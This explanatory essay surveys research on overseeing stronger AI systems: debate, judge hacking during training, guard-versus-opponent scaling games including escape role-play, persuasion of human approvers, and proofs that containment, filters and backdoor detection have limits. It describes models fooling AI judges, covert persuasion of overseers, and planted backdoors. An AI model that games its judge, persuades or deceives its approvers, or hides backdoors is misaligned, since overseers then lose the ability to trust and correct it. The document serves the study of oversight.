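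If the debaters have unlimited ability, a judge can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is which player would win from a given position in the board game Hex if both played perfectly. Nobody could work this out directly on a large board.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a less tidy debate might work in code review. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob replies that one step calls a library that doesn't behave as she says. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the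 version without understanding the rest of the change.

An author skilled enough to fool a human reviewer might therefore lose to an equally skilled AI critic. But this works only if the critic wants to win, can find the wrong step, and can convince the judge that it is wrong. If the two debaters are copies of one model, the critic might cooperate with the author or share its blind spots.

### Flaws that neither side can find

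Alice can sometimes make a false argument whose flaw Bob can't locate, even though he knows there is one. For example, take a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and that neither debater can factor. Alice claims it is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she picks some number X below the square root and splits her argument in two:

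- There is no prime factor below X.
- There is no prime factor between X and the square root.

Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using tests that don't find its factors, so he knows that one of Alice's two claims is false. But he can't always tell which. If he could, he could keep halving the range until he found the factor, and he can't factor the number.

In this example the judge could trust Bob's test. Most subjects have no such test, so Bob can only say that Alice must have made a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument, so the judge learns nothing from it. Checking steps at random helps little if only one in a thousand is wrong. This *obfuscated arguments problem* came up in 2020 when people held practice debates about physics.

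Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different form of debate to deal with the problem. Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob could give each claim a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that he is wrong, and she loses.

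The new rules also make it harder for Alice to win when she is right. Bob can slightly doubt many of her claims at once, so she needs an argument that still holds when his estimates change a little. In code review, she might have to supply so many tests that the program looks sound even if no single test is convincing. Some true conclusions have no such argument, so the judge will reject them. An overseer who used this method would lose some useful work but shouldn't often approve something false.

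The main theorem meant to show that the method works was wrong in an early version because of how it defined a sturdy argument. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

### Debates with real judges

Experiments have given debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Human judges chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

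Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when the judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, so an overseer should be wary of relying on one adviser, even a very capable one. But 57.6% is still poor, since guessing would give 50%. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant in their own test.

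Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and also acted as its critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

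In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs is a small sample, but before relying on a critic, an overseer could measure whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge still checks what it says.

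Earlier results also vary. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that after debates about COVID-19, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) finds that AI debaters argue more persuasively for what they believe. This would help a judge only when the debaters' beliefs are true, but the questions in that experiment had no correct answers.

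In experiments between 2022 and 2024, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues recount that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is discouraging for oversight, because overseers often have the evidence in front of them but can't understand it.

### Training a model to please its judge

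Developers also use AI judges in training, rewarding a model for answers the judge accepts. The model then has thousands of chances to find the judge's errors.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, using judges that couldn't see the correct answers. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even the best judge accepted a neatly written solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

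The models fooled better judges less often. With only 12 combinations of judge and model, Wang could not tell whether this depended on the judge's own quality or on the gap between judge and model. If the judge's quality matters more, improving the judge would help even if the models improve just as fast.

A critic can make such training safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on harder maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to approve wrong answers. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

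The critic raised the model's best accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But without the critic, accuracy fell after its peak, and a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for good explanations. They think debaters will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

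Earlier research had given more hope that weak supervision might be enough. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could become more accurate than their teachers, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Other researchers then tested it on image recognition and worked on a theory of when it happens. But Burns's strong models learned from a fixed set of answers and got no reward for finding their teachers' mistakes. The models that Wang and Kenton trained did get such a reward, as would any AI system that benefits from its overseer's approval.

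### Rating guards and opponents

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. It treats oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. Every AI model plays both roles against the others and gets a separate Elo rating for each, because a model may be much better at one role than the other.

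Next, they relate these ratings to the model's general ability, g. They measure g by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, though they acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure. They assume that a model's rating in the game is:

- a fixed minimum, if g is below some level g₁
- the minimum + α × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and a higher level g₂
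- a fixed maximum, if g is above g₂

A toddler who can't yet play chess is below g₁. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses are above g₂, where extra intelligence makes no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, α is the number of rating points a player gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. If α is ½ for both sides and the game favours neither, an opponent with a 400-point lead in general ability has a 200-point lead in the game. By the Elo formula, the guard then wins 24% of the time, compared with 9% if α is 1.

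Engels and colleagues first tried this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The best strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16. They asked AI models to write programs that play the game. The weakest models all wrote about equally bad programs. Above that level, the programs got steadily better as the models got stronger, and stopped improving once models had found the best strategy.

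They then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the guard's estimated chance of success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly hostile | Guard | 13.5% |
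| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but it also has a higher chance baseline. A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while a guard who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. More capable judges were right more often, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. This is encouraging, but the pattern held on only three of the four question sets tested.

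In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster than guards because more capable models more often produced a hidden behaviour that worked, not because their hidden behaviours were harder to notice.

The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues calculated them from lines fitted to the results, instead of counting wins at exactly that gap. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. People could easily have noticed many of the hidden behaviours, and an AI playing a character who wants to escape is very different from an AI that is trying to escape. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the ratings don't describe today's systems.

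### Overseeing in stages

An overseer might handle a large capability gap in stages. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the strongest. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game.

Nobody has run such a chain in these games, but its chance of success is easy to calculate if the stages are independent. Suppose that α is 1 for both sides and the strongest model is 400 points above the first guard in general ability. Let A be the number of points by which the task favours the guard when both sides are equally able. With n equal stages,

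chance of success at each stage = 1/(1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400))

Every stage has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is this number multiplied by itself n times.

| Number of stages | Task favours neither side (A = 0) | Task favours the guard by 400 points (A = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

If the task favours neither side, using two stages reduces the gap at each one to 200 points. This raises the guard's chance of winning each stage from 9.1% to 24.0%, but the guard has to win both. To match its chance with a single stage, it would need a 30.2% chance at each of the two. Adding more stages lowers the overall chance further. The guard is still the weaker player however small the gap becomes, so each stage multiplies its overall chance by less than half.

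If the task favours the guard by 400 points, this exactly cancels the opponent's greater ability, and a single stage is an even contest. With two stages, the guard is effectively 200 points ahead at each and wins each one 76.0% of the time. It needs only 70.7% at each to match the odds of a single stage, so the second stage helps. With three stages, the guard's chance at each rises to 82.3%, but this doesn't make up for the extra chance to fail, so three stages are worse than two.

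Staging therefore works only when the task already gives the guard an advantage, and it helps more when the model is much stronger than the guard. To have a 99% chance of overseeing a model that is 400 points stronger, a guard needs an advantage of about 1,200 points with one stage and 1,120 with two. If the model is 2,000 points stronger, ten stages reduce the advantage needed from about 2,800 points to 1,400.

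Real stages may not be independent. If the second model deceives the first guard, it becomes the guard of the third, and every later stage relies on an untrustworthy model. Overseers would also have to repeat the process for each new system. With a 99% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one failure would pass 50% by the 69th attempt.

### When the system argues its case

An AI system may argue for its actions to the person who has to approve them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Each persuader held text conversations with members of the public about a British policy issue. The debaters moved people's opinions by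 an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

Some of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. The AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, although people were only giving away part of a £1 bonus.

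Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its average message had 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters' had 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

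Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human. None of the participants was deciding whether to approve an action, and an approver would know more about the subject, might expect deception and could ask for evidence. Even so, a conversation with the system could sway an approver who is inclined to refuse.

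Overseers can limit how persuasive a system is, because they control how it communicates with them. They could require short written requests, allow only a few factual claims in each, and have someone else check those claims before the approver reads them. Word limits also helped the judge in Kenton's experiment. However, a strict limit, such as 50 words, would be too short to explain some safe actions.

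When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to help an approver, whose decision usually takes effect long before then.

### Persuasion over weeks

An AI system might also try to influence its overseers gradually, without arguing openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

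Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was probably real but only a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason was that the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. Even those who saw the arguments changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because the chatbot's arguments were so brief.

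An AI system that asks for approval doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because the request is already about what it wants. The open conversation is therefore the better guide to what might happen. The covert result is more relevant to a system that spends months encouraging its overseers to trust it in general, and in that case the result is mildly reassuring. People in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the other participants trusted theirs.

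The researchers had told the chatbot to be subtle, and a more capable system might persuade people more effectively without being noticed. But anything it does to persuade people has to appear in what it writes. An organisation can therefore have someone outside the conversations read the records, or compare the system's answers to different people who ask the same thing.

### When the approver stops looking

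An approver can miss a serious problem even if the system doesn't try to persuade them of anything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that caused a visible failure, or had a fault that the available checks didn't catch. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the other faults while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of the fault.

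The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is a reasonable way to save effort with a reliable tool, but with a system that might be hostile, it means the approver pays least attention after a long run of good behaviour, when the system has most to gain from a single bad action.

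The volume of AI output makes the problem worse. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes for each change can check 24 in an eight-hour day, and a team of AI agents could produce that many in a few minutes. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that approval procedures developed around the pace of human work. A human colleague will also usually say when they are unsure, whereas an AI system tends to sound equally fluent whether or not it has good reasons.

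Dykstra accepts that approvers will never fully understand what they approve. He wants each approval to record what evidence supports the action, what the approver is assuming, what nobody knows, and who is responsible. If an assumption later proves false, the organisation can then find every decision that relied on it. This wouldn't help an approver spot a well-hidden flaw, but it would make it harder to approve an action without examining it.

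Organisations can also ask for approval less often. The system can take low-risk actions without permission if they are easy to undo, which leaves the approver time to spend an hour on each of the few remaining requests. To test whether these longer reviews work, the organisation could occasionally insert a harmless fault into a request and count how many approvers find it. This would measure how well approvers catch faults that people thought of, but a superhuman system may come up with others.

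## What theory proves cannot be guaranteed

An approver who catches every planted fault may still miss a fault that nobody thought to plant. Overseers would prefer a check that is guaranteed to catch every harmful program, request or model. Computer scientists have proved that several guarantees of this kind are impossible, however clever the defender is. Each proof applies only to a specific guarantee, so a slightly weaker one may still be achievable.

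### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell which will happen for every program and input. This task is called the *halting problem*, and computer scientists call yes-or-no problems that no program can solve in every case *undecidable*.

Suppose that a program called Oracle could always correctly predict whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Somebody could then write a second program that runs Oracle on its own code and runs forever if Oracle predicts that it will stop, or stops if Oracle predicts that it will run forever. Oracle would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

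Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to AI. Their argument, which they had already made in a 2016 draft of the paper, goes like this:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Build a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
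3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Running Harm on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Under that assumption, its overseers couldn't rule out the troublesome cases in advance.

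Rice's theorem is more general. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine had arrived. But Yampolskiy points out in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that such limits don't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance.

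The containment theorem doesn't depend on the capability gap. The troublesome program can be short and simple, and a superintelligent checker would fail on it just as a human would. The theorem also applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but that doubt doesn't follow from the theorem.

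### Running only what can be checked

The theorem rules out a checker that covers every program, always reaches an answer and is never wrong. A defender doesn't need all three properties. For example, the checker could sometimes return "can't tell", and the defender could refuse to run any program the checker hadn't cleared.

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, objects in IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would know whether a containment program was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. A time limit would settle this if the defender rejected every program not cleared by the deadline. The defender would turn away some harmless programs, which would make the system less useful but no less safe.

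Developers can also build systems that are easier to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a small set of parts already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them would be safe.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a fixed number of steps, because a system that never stops may never produce an output to check. A language model meets this condition if its developers limit the length of its answers. An agent may not, because it runs the model repeatedly until a task is done. Its developers would have to limit the whole loop.

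If a system always stops, testing it on every input is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Even 40 characters of text, at 8 bits each, allow 2^320 inputs, or about 2 × 10^96, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The tester would also have to specify which outputs are acceptable, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected the idea of restricting the programs. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted software, such as train scheduling, whereas people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. AI has since made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software, but nobody can prove that a large AI model is harmless, so their objection still holds for such models.

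The impossibility argument is weaker against barriers around the model. An overseer who disconnects a program from the network must be right that it is disconnected, but does not have to predict everything it might do. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes the related point that the theorem does not rule out practical work on AI safety.

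An undecidable problem can also have many cases that people can solve. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with *busy beavers*, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 nobody knew the winner among programs with five internal states, and researchers had been unable to resolve about 40 candidates. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that the winner was a program two researchers had found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps.

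### Filters that are weaker than the model

AI companies often place filters around a model. An input filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output filter blocks harmful answers. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that both kinds of filter have limits.

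Their main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is some AI model and some source of harmful requests such that no input filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The filter's developers may practise on the model beforehand, but the filter has no access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

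The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a set amount of work to solve. In a version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, you start with a number and square it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes.

Suppose n is 8,051 and the solver must find the result after a million squarings. Anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and can use this to find the same result with about 50 multiplications. Real puzzles use much larger numbers, because 8,051 is easy to factor.

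The claim that solvers have no shortcut is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that no efficient method exists for some mathematical problem.

In the proof, recognising a harmful request takes more computation than the filter can do but less than the model can do. The filter fails because it runs out of time, however well its developers designed it.

The theorem applies only when there is a large gap between the model's computing time and the filter's. Ball and colleagues note that the gap is usually t steps for the model against t^ε for the filter, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model could spend a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps. It would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing. Overseers can narrow the gap by giving the filter more time or by limiting how much computing the model may spend on each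 request.

They can also accept a narrower range of requests. The theorem requires the innocent requests to be varied, so it doesn't apply to a system that accepts only four commands.

Filters do worse if the model and the attacker share a secret. Even a filter with far more computing power than the model can fail, much as an eavesdropper can't tell that two people have agreed on a code phrase. Ball and colleagues say such cooperation may be uncommon today. It would matter more to an organisation that suspects its own model of working with an outsider.

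### Harm that shows only later

An output filter receives the answer as well as the request, which makes its task easier when the harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues focus on harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer.

For any model, there is provably a second model that runs about as fast and gives answers that are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing power than either model.

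The proof constructs both the model and the measure of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, notes that prompts that were harmless by the original measure can count as harmful by the new one. The theorem therefore shows that some conceivable harms are impossible to recognise in advance, but not that these include the harms people worry about, such as break-ins.

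Ball and colleagues conclude that sometimes the only way to judge an output is to act on it and see what happens. A shop could test a new pricing plan this way by trying it in one branch for a week, but overseers can't safely test an irreversible action like this.

### Can judgment be separate from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues picture a powerful AI as a brain in a vat, with a filter on either side. They argue that the filters can't make the AI safe, because judgment can't be separated from intelligence. In a later version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they add that developers should put at least as many resources into safety as into capability, and that government auditors should have access to a model's weights.

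This is a problem for plans to use a weaker, trustworthy AI to guard a more powerful one. Ball and colleagues ask why, if the guard has to be as capable as the model, we shouldn't just use the guard and discard the model. One possible answer is that guarding is a narrower job. A guard that only answers yes or no needs no passwords or internet access, so it could do less damage if it proved untrustworthy.

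The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the slogan about judgment. They are about computing power, which isn't the same as intelligence, and they show that an outside filter with less computing power than the model can't protect every possible model. They don't show that a filter with equal computing power and access to the weights would succeed.

### How often filters fail

The model in the proof looks for a hidden puzzle in each request, solves it and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour "contrived", but they argue that an outside filter should work whatever is inside the model, so a single counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. They add that flaws which look artificial in theory have caused real damage. In 2016, for instance, thieves exploited what had seemed like a theoretical edge case in Ethereum, a system for running financial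 contracts, and stole more than $60 million.

Ball and colleagues also cite experiments in which models complied with their training objectives in some situations but not others. These results make hidden modes of behaviour more plausible, though the behaviour observed was very different from that of the model in the proof. A company guards one particular model, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that model is among the bad ones.

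A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often failures occur, so that has to be measured. In experiments reported in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), harmful answers became less common as researchers raised the filter's budget from 1 query to 16. The rate then levelled off and was still above zero at 64 queries. These results cover only the filters and prompts tested, and a better filter might do better.

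A measured failure rate is most useful for predicting accidents. An attacker will search for the failures, so a defender also needs to know how hard they are to find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Access to a model's weights may not be enough either. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret control a model's decisions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it charges customers for tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank's tests don't reveal the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

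Suppose a company trains a model that decides applications for a bank. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results about backdoors in such models, both of which assume that certain computational problems are hard to solve. One result covers the case where the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company can then put a backdoor in any such model, and without the backdoor's secret key, the bank has no feasible way to find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree.

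The second result applies even if the bank has the weights and training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the altered network from a clean one.

This also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method reliably produces models whose decisions never flip when the input changes slightly. If the method can carry an undetectable backdoor, a model that looks the same could have, for every input, a slight change that flips its decision.

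*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 result for inspectors with full access covers only single-layer networks. Other researchers have extended it to arbitrary networks, including language models, using *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. The kind of obfuscation this requires is still impractical.

### Who controlled the training

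These theorems assume that the attacker trains the model. An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule for when to misbehave, using only the labels on the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn any rule the model can by repeating the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

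Kaneko tested this on four language models. In one experiment, the models saw lists of 16 numbers, and the secret rule for when to misbehave depended on a single position in the list. The models learned the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, the models and the defender both did about as well as a coin toss.

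The defender still needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and full access to a model doesn't automatically provide them. An attacker may stay hidden just by making the triggers rare enough.

A company that trains its own model is better placed than the bank, because it can choose the random numbers itself. It loses this advantage if it lets an AI system run the training without checking what the system did. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring whoever trains a model to prove that they followed the agreed method, using random numbers from a source the customer trusts. This works best when the customer already knows which method to use and is only buying computing power.

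### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that no test can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without checking for germs first.

They start with a much simpler case. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. You want 37 + 45 and don't know whether the program gets it right. You could proceed like this:

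1. Pick a random number, such as 62.
2. Have the program calculate 37 + 62, which is 99.
3. Have it calculate 45 − 62, which is −17, or 83 when the numbers wrap around.
4. Have it add 99 and 83, which gives 182, or 82 after dropping the first digit.

The result is 82, the same as 37 + 45. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If you repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer, you will almost certainly be right, without ever finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

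A real attacker wouldn't scatter errors at random, so Goldwasser and colleagues choose their queries more carefully. One of their methods applies when the true answer is close to a *linear function*, in which each feature of the input adds a fixed amount per unit. To find the answer for one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and calculates the answer from the two results. Each point taken alone looks like an ordinary input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect either. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

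The method can magnify the model's ordinary errors. In its basic form, if the input has n features, the guaranteed limit on error is 20n times the model's usual error. For a model that values houses from ten features and is usually within £100, the method would guarantee only that a valuation is within £20,000. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version with smaller errors, but it requires the noise in the true answers to be harmless.

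These methods assume only one thing about the model, that it is accurate on average, which a defender can test. They also assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows of such a pattern for good legal advice or safe computer code, so the methods don't yet help with the models that worry overseers most.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies defence against a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger. It reports that, for a defender with realistic computing power, this is easier than learning the model's whole task, but becomes impossible if the model comes from a class rich enough to support obfuscation.

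### If the cryptography fails

The containment theorem doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard, so no discovery about encryption could overturn it. The main filter theorems and the 2022 backdoor results do make such assumptions, and are only as certain as those assumptions are. Ball and colleagues note that quantum computers could break time-lock puzzles based on repeated squaring. Newer puzzles rely instead on a problem called *learning with errors*, which researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

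An AI system that found a fast way to solve these problems could undermine encryption that defenders rely on. The proof that certain filters and backdoor detectors are impossible would also no longer hold. Defenders would still have to build those filters and detectors, and would need to know the new method, which an attacker might keep secret.

Not every result in these two families would be affected. When a model and an attacker share a long enough secret, they can hide one harmful request from any filter without relying on a hardness assumption. Some backdoors would also remain undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect. It works in a restricted class of deep networks, whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers.

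The backdoor lets its owner alter any input substantially while barely changing the network's output. Clean networks also have pairs of inputs like this, so finding one doesn't prove tampering. In small tests on a single layer, the outputs from the owner's pairs were roughly 200 to 400 million times closer together than those from the best pairs other methods found. Only this advantage depends on a hardness assumption. If the assumption failed, other people could find such pairs too, but the backdoor would be no easier to detect.

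## Encryption against a better mathematician

Bank payments, software updates and private messages rely on hardness assumptions like those behind undetectable backdoors. Cryptographers trust these unproved assumptions mainly because capable people have tried and failed to find fast attacks. An AI system that is better at mathematics than those people might find one.

### How a hard problem protects a message

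*RSA*, an encryption method from the 1970s that is still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Here is an example with unrealistically small numbers:

1. The owner of the key multiplies two secret primes, 83 and 97, and publishes the product, 8,051, along with the number 5.
2. You want to send the owner the number 42. You calculate 42^5, divide by 8,051 and send the remainder, which is 7,400.
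3. The owner calculates 7,400^3149, divides by 8,051 and gets a remainder of 42.

The private key is 3,149. To find it, the owner subtracted 1 from each prime and multiplied the results, which gives 82 × 96 = 7,872. The owner then found a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when you multiply it by 5 and divide by 7,872. Anybody who can factor 8,051 can do the same. A typical RSA key today uses a product of 617 digits.

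A *digital signature* works roughly in reverse. The owner creates it with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Computers use signatures to confirm that an update came from the software's maker, so an attacker who recovered the maker's private key could sign a malicious update.

AES encrypts data once two computers share a secret key. It scrambles the data in repeated rounds, and its security doesn't rest on a single, simply stated problem. Cryptographers assume that no attack on the version with a 128-bit key is much faster than trying all 2^128 keys.

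A proof that factoring is hard would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Without such a proof, the evidence that factoring is hard consists largely of failed attacks.

### What failed attacks are worth

The US standards agency, NIST, chooses ciphers through open competitions in which experts spend years attacking each other's designs. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) collects 183 candidates from four of these competitions, nearly all of which lost. At least 47 have known practical attacks. Most of these dropped out early, but one, SIKE, reached the fourth round before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

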